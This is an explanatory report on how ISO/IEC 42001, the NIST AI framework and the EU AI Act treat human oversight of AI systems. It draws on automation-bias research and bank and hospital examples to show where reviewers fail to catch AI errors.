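# Human oversight requirements in AI management systems, and where they fail in practice

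## What is an AI management system, and what counts as human oversight?

An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its development or use of artificial intelligence. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can have one, as can a bank that uses AI to score loan applications or the firm that sells the bank its scoring model. The international standard for such systems is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. An organisation can have an outside auditor check its system against the standard and certify it if it passes.

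Organisations that run an AI management system usually name human oversight as one of their main safeguards. This means that people monitor the AI system and have the ability and authority to disregard, correct or stop it. Oversight arrangements differ greatly in which errors they can catch, and a conscientious overseer can still miss wrong outputs.

### What a certificate covers

The nearest everyday parallel is ISO 9001, the management-system standard for quality. If a kettle factory holds an ISO 9001 certificate, an auditor has found that it runs its processes as the standard requires: somebody is responsible for quality, staff record complaints, and managers trace faults to their causes. The certificate does not mean that the auditor tested the kettles, and a factory with well-run processes can still consistently produce poorly designed ones.

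ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with other management-system standards, such as those for quality, safety, security and privacy, according to the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). A bank's certificate therefore concerns how the bank manages its credit-scoring model, not whether the model scores people correctly or whether the loan officers who check it notice its mistakes.

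The standard distinguishes between requirements, controls and guidance. A requirement is something the organisation must do, and is marked with "shall". A control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as making a loan officer approve every refusal. The organisation selects its controls after assessing its own risks. Guidance is advice on how to carry out a control, usually worded with "should", and the organisation has to consider it but need not follow it. How strictly a sentence about human review binds a certified organisation therefore depends on where it appears in the standard.

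The drafters added a note to the definition of a control, saying that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". They also defined conformity (fulfilment of a requirement) separately from effectiveness (the extent to which an organisation carries out what it planned and gets the results it planned for), so an organisation can conform without being very effective.

### One loan application under three arrangements

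Suppose a boat repairer applies for a bank loan. Her income is high in summer and close to nothing in winter. The bank's model classifies her income as unstable and mistakenly recommends refusal, even though she has earned about the same total every year for a decade.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, if a model recommends refusing a loan, the applicant hears nothing until a loan officer has acted on the recommendation. If the officer checks the bank statements and sees a seasonal pattern, she can override the model, which means replacing its output with her own decision. If she clicks "approve", the bank sends the refusal in her name.

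With a human on the loop, the model decides and a person monitors the decisions and intervenes in exceptions. The boat repairer's refusal goes out the same afternoon. An officer steps in when a case stands out because of a score close to the cut-off, a complaint, or an alert from the software. Her score was far from the cut-off, so nothing drew attention to her file, and nobody will read it unless she complains.

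Under the third arrangement, people review the model's aggregate performance rather than individual applications. Every quarter, a team compares the model's decisions with what happened afterwards. The team may find that the model refuses seasonal workers far more often than their repayment records justify, and have the model corrected or withdrawn. This review can reveal patterns that no single file would show. But it comes too late to help the boat repairer, and if the error in her case was isolated, the averages would not reveal it.

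A bank can combine all three, and many sensible designs would. But the policy statement "staff oversee the model's decisions" is true of each of them, so a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone would have seen this application before the refusal went out.

### Being there, having the power, noticing the error

Even the strictest of these arrangements guarantees only that the officer in the loop is present, in the sense that the process cannot finish without her. She may have the authority to reverse the model on her own judgment, or she may need a manager's signature and an explanation for every reversal. She also may or may not detect the model's errors. A bank can establish her presence from a log and her authority from a job description. To find out whether she detects errors, it has to compare her decisions with answers known to be correct.

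Human operators can be present and still fail to catch a system's errors, and people have died as a result. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts how the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators later found that the system's operators had gone along with its threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms from this kind of over-reliance that range from false legal accusations to death.

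### Automation bias

Researchers call the tendency behind such cases automation bias, which means relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person accepts the machine's answer instead of doing the checking she would otherwise have done.

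It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong machine advice, as when the loan officer signs the mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot fails to correct a slow drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alert and he had stopped comparing the altimeter with the flight plan. Errors of omission are harder to spot afterwards because there is no bad advice to find.

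Jovchevski and colleagues stress that a mistake made with a machine's help is automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence available. If the boat repairer's file contained no bank statements, the officer who signed the refusal lacked the evidence she needed and was not biased. They separate a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the available evidence, from a strong form, in which she has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Requiring the officer to open the statements might correct the weak form, but it does little for an officer who reads them and concludes that the model must have information she lacks.

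They also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. An officer with forty seconds per file has no real chance to check anything, and calling her biased blames her thinking for a fault in the staffing plan. The organisation's choice between these two diagnoses matters a lot in an audit or an inquiry.

### The founding experiments

Mosier, Skitka and a few colleagues did much of the early work, some with airline pilots and some with undergraduates. The two strands are easy to confuse because their author lists overlap, their titles are similar, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presented student and commercial-pilot experiments as parallel parts of one programme.

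Researchers studied pilots first. In a 1992 study by Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them complied, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The pilots in the 1998 paper flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most dials. The researchers gave them scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Experience did not generally protect them, and the more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than the less experienced ones.

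The best-controlled numbers, however, come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each student flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to stay on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons whenever any of four gauges strayed into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka's team told this group that the instruments were always accurate but that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

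Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events using the same instruments. (Skitka gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent in her discussion, but the mean in her results works out at 59 per cent.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. There is no comparison group for the directives because students without the aid received none.

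The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right on the other 88 events and helped a good deal there. The totals correctly show that the aid was an improvement, but they don't show that its users missed around two in five of the events it failed to announce. The students missed these events even though they underestimated the aid, estimating that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94.

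Skitka's second experiment tested whether adding a second person reduces errors. In it, 144 students did the same task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directives made no significant difference either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen. Only explicit training about the two types of error had an effect. It reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with the normal instructions to 2.59, but did not change errors of omission. The second students also had arithmetic problems to work on, so they were not monitoring full-time, but few second reviewers in an office do so either.

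The participants in the first experiment, published as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, were novices earning course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) correctly described them as student volunteers on a basic simulator, and anyone who quotes the experiment's figures should do the same. The pilot studies give good reason to think that trained professionals make the same kinds of error, but not that they make them at the same rate.

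### Measuring the bias, and its opposite

The student experiment measured errors of omission by comparing people who had the aid with people who did not. Errors of commission can be measured more directly. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed counting the cases in which a person makes a correct judgment, then sees wrong advice from the machine and changes to the wrong answer. Because the person was right before seeing the advice, the advice is the most likely cause of the error.

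In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's predictions on view. They abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7 per cent, within the 6 to 11 per cent range the paper cites from the earlier review.

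Such percentages depend on what one divides by. In a made-up example, a loan officer judges 100 applications alone and then sees the model's answers, 20 of which are wrong. She had initially been right on 15 of those 20, and she now changes three of them to the wrong answer. Those three are 20 per cent of the 15 cases but only 3 per cent of all 100 applications. The first figure measures how well the officer withstands bad advice, while the second also depends on how often the model gives it. The method also requires a record of the officer's first judgment, which doesn't exist in offices where reviewers see the model's answer before forming their own.

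Counting how often people agree with an AI system is not enough to assess human oversight, because agreement is desirable when the system is right, and the person might have reached the same answer unaided. A single agreement rate also combines helpful changes of mind with harmful ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 radiography study, found that participants' diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

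Measures of influence have the same blind spot. A common one for numerical estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues discuss, is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a loan officer thinks an applicant can repay 400 a month, sees the model's estimate of 600, and settles on 500, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The weight measures only how far she moved toward the model's estimate. It would be 0.5 whether the estimate was accurate or absurd, so it can't be used to judge whether she should have moved.

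The officer should often have moved further towards the model's advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice, although halfway would generally be reasonable for a well-meant and independent opinion. Rejecting correct machine output is called under-reliance, and psychologists have studied it as "disuse" of automation and as "algorithm aversion". Jovchevski and colleagues point to experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err then avoided it, even though it outperformed human judgment. A high override rate is therefore no more reassuring for the bank than a low one. An officer who reverses the model's decision on thirty files may have approved sound borrowers like the boat repairer, or people who were never going to repay.

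## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of human oversight?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an organisation to have a person check its AI system's outputs. The phrase "human oversight" appears only in the guidance on implementing the standard's 38 controls, mostly in lists of things an organisation could do. It does not appear in the controls themselves or in clauses 4 to 10, which set the requirements every certified organisation must meet. However, an organisation that chooses human review as a safeguard takes on binding duties, which can be demanding.

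The 2023 wording, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, is still current. European standards bodies approved it without modification in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). ISO lists no amendment among its AI committee's projects, although the committee has begun a separate guide to implementing the standard.

### How the standard is built

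Clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists the 38 controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Two further annexes are for information only.

Annexes A and B both carry the label "normative", which can suggest that everything in them is compulsory. The verbs differ, though, as University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides, points out. The drafters even repeat each control at the head of its guidance with the verb changed. Under A.9.2 an organisation "shall" define and document its processes for responsible use of AI, and under B.9.2 it "should". (They seem to have overlooked one control, on data preparation, which keeps its "shall" in both places.)

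The introductions to the annexes limit them further. According to A.1, an organisation need not use every control and can design its own, so the "shall" in a control binds only an organisation that has selected it. According to B.1, an organisation can modify the guidance or replace it with its own approach, and it does not have to justify which parts it followed. The duty to consider the guidance comes from clause 6.1.3. The Edinburgh slides advise organisations to follow the guidance where possible, which is sensible but stronger than the standard's wording.

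### What the binding clauses cover

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles" and make them known within the organisation. It specifies only two responsibilities: ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard, and reporting on its performance to top management. A loan officer who can overrule a credit model might well hold a relevant role, but the bank decides whether that role counts as relevant.

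Under clause 6.1.4, the organisation must assess how its AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the organisation must record the result and consider it when assessing risks. Foreseeable misuse could include staff accepting outputs without checking them, but the clause does not mention this, so an assessor could overlook it.

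Human review usually enters the management system through clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment. After assessing its risks, the organisation decides how to treat them and which controls it needs. It then compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and adds any others it needs. It lists the controls in a statement of applicability, which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Finally, the organisation draws up a treatment plan, and the responsible managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

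The comparison with Annex A is meant to reveal forgotten safeguards, but none of the annex's 38 controls covers human review. A bank that never thought of having someone check its model's refusals could therefore complete the comparison without noticing the omission. Clause 6.1.1 also lets the bank set its own criteria for acceptable risk. If its managers accept the risk of wrongful refusals, the bank can fully automate the decisions and still conform to the standard.

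Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, ensure that they have it, and keep evidence. If it trains people to close a gap, it must evaluate whether the training worked. The standard defines competence fairly strictly, as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. But an organisation may base its judgement of competence on education, training or experience, and none of these shows that someone can spot a machine's mistakes. Experience did not generally protect the airline pilots in the 1998 study from missing them.

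The remaining clauses concern whether controls work. Under 8.1, the organisation must implement its chosen controls, monitor their effectiveness, and consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results. Under 8.3, it must verify that its treatment plan is effective and revise the plan if it is not. Under 9.1, it must decide what to measure and when, and choose methods that give valid results. These clauses apply to human review only if the organisation has chosen it as a control, and then in the same way as to encryption or data backups.

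Laws and contracts can also make oversight compulsory. Clause 4.2 requires an organisation to identify the relevant requirements of interested parties, such as regulators and customers, and to decide which of those requirements its management system will address. Its AI policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements. A company subject to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, must therefore treat oversight as mandatory, but the obligation comes from the Act rather than the standard.

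### What the guidance contains

Human oversight first appears in B.3.2, the guidance on roles and responsibilities, as one of a dozen examples of areas that can require defined roles. B.4.6, on human resources, lists "roles related to human oversight" among those an organisation can need to staff, along with data scientists and security experts.

B.5.3 suggests that organisations recording impact assessments consider describing the oversight capabilities, processes and tools available to avoid harm. Under B.6.1.3, organisations that develop AI should consider human oversight requirements in their development processes, especially if the system can affect people.

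B.8.2, on information for users, lists a dozen kinds of information that an organisation can provide, including how and when to override the system and what human oversight it needs. Even telling a loan officer how to overrule the model is therefore optional.

The fullest passage is in B.9.3, on objectives for responsible use. The organisation should determine at which stages of the AI system's life cycle to incorporate objectives for "meaningful human oversight", a phrase the drafters do not define. They then list what this can include:

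- having human reviewers check outputs, with authority to override the system's decisions
- applying human oversight where the system's instructions make it a condition of acceptable use
- monitoring the system's performance, including the accuracy of its outputs
- reporting concerns about outputs and their effects on people
- reporting concerns about changes in the system's performance
- considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate for the intended use

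The last item should logically come first. If an error causes harm within seconds, or if reviewers have no independent evidence to check, the organisation may do better to leave the decision with people than to automate it and add a reviewer. But the standard lists this question as only one of six possibilities, and an organisation can conform without asking it.

B.9.3 is firmer about training. People involved in oversight should be trained, and should understand the system's documentation and their own duties. It covers the reviewer's presence and authority, but not how many cases she can handle in an hour, whether she should form her own view before seeing the output, or how anyone would find out whether she catches errors. The monitoring it describes is of the system's accuracy, not the reviewer's.

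The guidance closest to a test of the human reviewer is B.6.2.4, on verification and validation. It suggests evaluating whether people who make decisions based on an AI system's outputs can adequately interpret them. This is useful, but a loan officer can understand a score and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

The guidance on operation and monitoring in B.6.2.6 covers errors, changes in performance, repairs, updates and support, but does not mention human oversight. It says that some performance assessments can require the controlled introduction of erroneous data. This is meant for assessing the AI system, but an organisation could also test its staff this way, by placing known mistakes (seeded errors) among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch them.

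B.9.2, on processes for responsible use, does not mention human oversight either. Its examples are required approvals, costs, sourcing rules and legal requirements, which concern whether to use a system at all.

B.9.4 mentions human oversight only briefly, but the control it accompanies, A.9.4, can in effect make a supplier's oversight instructions binding. A.9.4 requires an organisation to use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. If a bank selects this control and the supplier's manual requires a loan officer to confirm every refusal, the bank has to ensure that the officer does so. The supplier may have set this requirement without knowing anything about the officer's workload.

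The standard does not mention automation bias by name. Annex C, which is for information only, lists the level of automation as a possible source of risk and mentions "technology complacency" in connection with mature technology. It does not relate either to the people who check outputs.

### The control that guides keep inventing

Many compliance guides misdescribe the standard. In *ISO 42001*, Gierl (2026) calls "Human oversight (Annex A.8.4)" the primary operational control for organisations that use AI systems built by others, but A.8.4 actually requires a plan for telling users about incidents. Gierl correctly gives the total number of controls as 38, but his counts for the individual domains add up to only 27.

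He works for Schellman, which *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) describes as the first ISO 42001 certification body accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation board. He may well be right that auditors ask for logs, escalation records and proof of training. But they would have to base such a request on a control that the organisation chose, or on clauses such as 7.2 and 8.1, because A.8.4 is unrelated to these records.

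Other sources place the missing human oversight control elsewhere in Annex A. Hicomply's *ISO 42001 Controls Explained* (2025) divides the annex into eleven areas and names the fourth "Accountability and human oversight", but in the standard A.4 covers resources and the numbering stops at A.10. StartISO's *Human Oversight Requirements*, a training course page, cites an "Annex A.6.3" that does not exist.

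Control A.9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires only that an organisation define and document its processes for the responsible use of AI. ISMS.online's *What Does “Responsible Use” of AI Systems Really Require Under ISO 42001* overstates this when it claims that the control "insists" on named individuals with documented power to override or pause the AI. Sprinto's *Human oversight & human-in-the-loop evidence* claims that the standard requires human oversight, and that the standard "and related guidance" distinguish between humans in, on and out of the loop. These distinctions are useful, but the standard uses none of these terms.

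A sample *Statement of Applicability* from an online governance dashboard shows how the mistake could end up in an organisation's records. It lists "A.10.4 Human Oversight of AI Systems" as applicable and implemented, but the real A.10.4 requires an organisation to consider its customers' expectations and needs. An organisation that copied the entry would claim a control that does not exist and overlook the customer requirement. As evidence, the sample cites a documented accountability framework and designated system owners, neither of which shows that anyone reviews an output. The justification column is blank, although clause 6.1.3 requires a justification for every included control.

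Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* correctly says that not all Annex A controls are mandatory and that organisations must determine which apply to them. Many of the practices in the other guides are also worth adopting, but a customer who has read those guides may wrongly take a certificate as proof that someone with the power to reject each decision has reviewed it.

### Once an organisation chooses human review

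ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes few specific safeguards because it has to suit organisations as different as a hospital, a bank and a software firm. Instead, it requires each organisation to work out which safeguards it needs and then show that they work. This supports a stronger reading of the standard, in which the absence of a human-oversight control matters little because an organisation that relies on human review has made that review binding on itself.

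Under a note to its definition, the statement of applicability must reflect every control established to address an identified risk. A bank that relies on loan officers to catch wrongful refusals therefore cannot leave their review out of the statement as office routine. The officers' decisions affect the results the bank gets from its AI, so clause 7.2 applies to their competence. Clause 8.1 requires the bank to monitor whether their review is effective, and clause 8.3 requires it to revise its plan if the review is not.

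What counts as effective depends on the bank's planned results. If the planned result is "a loan officer approves every refusal", the bank can show complete success with a list of approvals. To show that "loan officers correct most wrongful refusals", it would have to find out which refusals were wrongful and how many of those the officers corrected. The standard doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require the planned results to include a detection rate.

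The definition of a control favours the more demanding approach, because an officer's approval modifies the risk of a wrongful refusal only if the officer sometimes withholds it. Counting approvals is also hard to defend as a valid measure of error detection under clause 9.1. On balance, an organisation that presents human review as protection against wrong outputs should have to show that reviewers catch them. But this conclusion takes several steps of interpretation, and an organisation could be certified without anyone insisting on that evidence.

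Even under the more demanding approach, Clause 8.1 requires an organisation only to consider corrective action when a control falls short. Its managers can also accept a higher remaining risk if they formally approve that decision. None of these duties applies to an organisation that never relied on human review.

### A hospital adopts a diagnostic assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that examines chest X-rays, marks suspected abnormalities and labels the remaining images "no finding". In the manual, the supplier restricts the system to adult patients and requires a radiologist to confirm every result. The details and figures in this example are made up.

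The hospital first establishes that it is a user of someone else's system. It then carries out an impact assessment, which covers the possible effects on patients. A missed tumour could delay treatment by months, and a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary scan or biopsy. The assessors also identify two foreseeable misuses. Staff might run the system on children, for whom the supplier has not validated it, and a doctor on a night shift might send a patient home based on a "no finding" label before any radiologist has seen the image.

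In its risk assessment, the hospital combines these consequences with an estimate of their likelihood, and concludes that the risk of the assistant missing a tumour without anyone noticing exceeds its own threshold. It considers not using the assistant, or having radiologists read each image before they see the assistant's result. It decides instead that a radiologist will read every image with the assistant's markings visible, and will have authority to override them without anyone else's permission.

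Annex A has no control for radiologist review, so the hospital adds its own to its statement of applicability. It also selects A.9.4 on intended use, A.6.2.8 on event logs, and A.3.3 on reporting concerns. A.3.3 gives a radiologist who notices a pattern of errors somewhere to report it. The hospital excludes some of the controls on developing AI, with the justification that the supplier builds the model. The medical director approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

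The radiologists are already qualified to read X-rays, but the hospital decides that they also need to know which abnormalities the assistant tends to miss, so it arranges a half-day course. Clause 7.2 requires the hospital to evaluate whether the course worked, and an attendance sheet would show only that the radiologists came. The hospital could test them before and after the course on images that the assistant got wrong.

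By the end of the first year, the hospital should hold at least the following records:

| Record | Clause | What the hospital might file |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment results | 6.1.4, 8.4 | Effects of missed findings and false alarms; foreseeable misuse |
| Risk assessment process and results | 6.1.2, 8.2 | The hospital's method and its rating of each risk |
| Statement of applicability and documentation of risk treatment | 6.1.3 | Radiologist review as a control, with its justification; the approved plan |
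| Evidence of competence | 7.2 | Qualifications, course records, test results |
| Evidence that processes ran as planned | 8.1 | Logs showing that a radiologist confirmed each result |
| Results of risk treatment | 8.3 | Findings on whether the review reduced the risk |
| Monitoring and measurement results | 9.1 | Whatever measures the hospital chose |
| Internal audit and management review results | 9.2, 9.3 | Audit findings; decisions on changes |
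| Nonconformities and corrective actions | 10.2 | For example, use of the system on a child, and the response |

These are only the records that the AI management system requires. Annex D recommends combining that system with sector standards, and for medicine it mentions ISO 13485 on quality management for medical devices and IEC 62304 on medical device software.

The outcome depends mainly on what the hospital measures under clause 9.1. Suppose it aimed for radiologists to correct at least 90 per cent of the assistant's errors. After six months, a panel of specialists re-reads 1,000 randomly chosen images without seeing the assistant's results or the original reports. The panel finds that the assistant was wrong on 40 images and that the radiologists corrected 26 of those errors, or 65 per cent. Of the 14 uncorrected errors, 11 were errors of omission and three were false alarms that the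 radiologist accepted.

The sample has only 40 errors, so the true correction rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 80 per cent, but even 80 per cent is well short of the goal. Clause 8.1 now requires the hospital to consider corrective action, and clause 8.3 requires it to review the risk treatment and update its plan, perhaps by having radiologists record their own reading before the assistant's markings appear.

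Suppose the hospital had instead set the goal that a radiologist would confirm every result. The logs would show 1,000 confirmations for the same 1,000 images, so the control would meet its target and nothing in the logs would prompt a review of the plan. With the same system and radiologists, the hospital would still miss the same 11 abnormalities, but it would have no reason to convene a panel and so would probably not find out about them.

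### How the NIST framework compares

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does include human oversight among its desired outcomes. Under Govern 3.2, an organisation has policies that define and differentiate the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them. Under Map 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. Map 3.4 covers the proficiency of the system's operators.

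NIST's crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that little of this has a binding counterpart in the standard. It matches Map 3.5 with three passages of the Annex B guidance and no clause or control. It matches Govern 3.2 with several more passages of guidance and one binding clause, 7.2 on competence.

An organisation can use the two together, because clause 6.1.3 of the ISO standard allows it to take controls from other sources. If the hospital added Map 3.5 to its statement of applicability, it would have to assess its review process as well as operate it. Map 3.5 does not specify what the assessment should measure, so the hospital would still have to choose between counting confirmations and counting corrected errors.

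## What do European law and the newer oversight standards add?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it for any system. The Act also names automation bias. But it does not set how many of a system's errors overseers must catch, and its oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on how to carry out oversight in practice. Data protection law already applies, but it concerns whether a person really made the decision.

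An AI system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already falls under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, education or asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

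The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which places the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own model would be both.

High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most systems. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the necessary standards and support tools were ready, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, set fixed dates instead. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Annex III uses, such as the bank's credit model, and the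 later one to products under EU safety law, which normally include diagnostic software like the hospital's. Both dates still stood in early October 2026.

### Article 14, item by item

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

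Article 14(4) then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a loan officer would need to know if the model handles seasonal income badly. She can only learn this from the manual if the provider tested for it.

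Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. This requirement concerns their awareness of the tendency rather than how many errors they catch. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, lists it as "prevention of automation bias", which is stronger than the Act's wording.

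The third item is interpreting the output correctly. If the model gives the boat repairer a score of 62, the officer has to know whether that is a probability of repayment, a rank among applicants or something else.

The fourth is the ability to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider can supply an override function, but only the bank can ensure that an officer who uses it does not get into trouble with her manager.

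Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.

None of this requires a person to approve every output. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further in its non-binding guidance, which predates the Omnibus. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, and advises against relying on later intervention because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. It also wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's final decision.

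To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In its example, an insulin-dosing system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

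### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares a person's face or other features with a database to identify them. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the second check from some of the cases that need it most.

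Skitka's experiment with pairs of students showed that a second reviewer does not automatically help, but her pairs shared the task, whereas the Act requires separate verification. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review fits the Act's wording better and stops one reviewer from influencing the other. Both would still see the same suggested match, however, so an incorrect one could mislead them both.

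### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires competence, but the Act adds authority and support. A bank cannot avoid these duties by accepting a higher risk.

According to VDE, the deployer's other main duties are to follow the system's instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

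Article 26 leaves open to interpretation how much support is "necessary". An officer with forty seconds per file arguably lacks that support, however well trained she is, but the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per decision.

### Can the law require someone to be aware of a bias?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly named one, and they found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. The Commission included the term in its first draft in April 2021. The European Parliament warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments, but the recitals of the final Act do not include this explanation.

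The duty is hard to define precisely because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to satisfy the duty with a paragraph in the manual saying that automation bias exists. They argue that this would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so measures to raise awareness have to work. If reviewers still show the bias, that could be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

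This reading suits the Article's purpose, but a provider could dispute it. The text says that people "can" effectively oversee the system and that the provider must "enable" them to stay aware, which sounds more like a duty to give them the opportunity than to achieve a result. Courts have not had to choose between the readings because the duties do not yet apply.

Awareness may also do little to reduce errors. In Skitka's second experiment, even explicit training left errors of omission unchanged. Conversely, a bank could reduce automation bias by giving its officers fewer files, without making them more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the Act is too narrow in asking only for awareness.

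Laux and Ruschemeier also recognise that a provider can lead officers to rely on the system too little. To protect itself, the provider might design the interface to cast doubt on the system's outputs, and officers would then reject sound recommendations. This would harm the bank and the applicants whom the model had correctly approved. The Act does not mention under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people, rather than AI systems, keep the power to decide.

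### Who answers for the bias?

The Act expressly places the duty about automation bias on the provider, but the bias occurs within the deployer's organisation. Laux and Ruschemeier compare this division of responsibility with the causes of the bias psychologists have identified. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, working environment, staff selection and much of the training.

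Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading it together with Article 14, which does. If lawmakers considered the bias important enough to name, then the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26 should include whatever reviewers need to deal with it. The deployer would then have to raise awareness of the bias as far as it controls the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier present this interpretation as plausible, not settled. Without it, a bank might conclude that the bias is its supplier's problem. The software firm would then be responsible for warning the officers, while the bank could set a pace that makes the warning useless.

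A breach would be difficult to prove against either of them. An officer who signs one wrongful refusal might have made the same mistake without the model. Researchers usually establish automation bias from many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-enacting an office's work under such conditions would probably cost too much for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable option for now. A psychologist could examine the training material, the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions for signs that reviewers paid too little attention.

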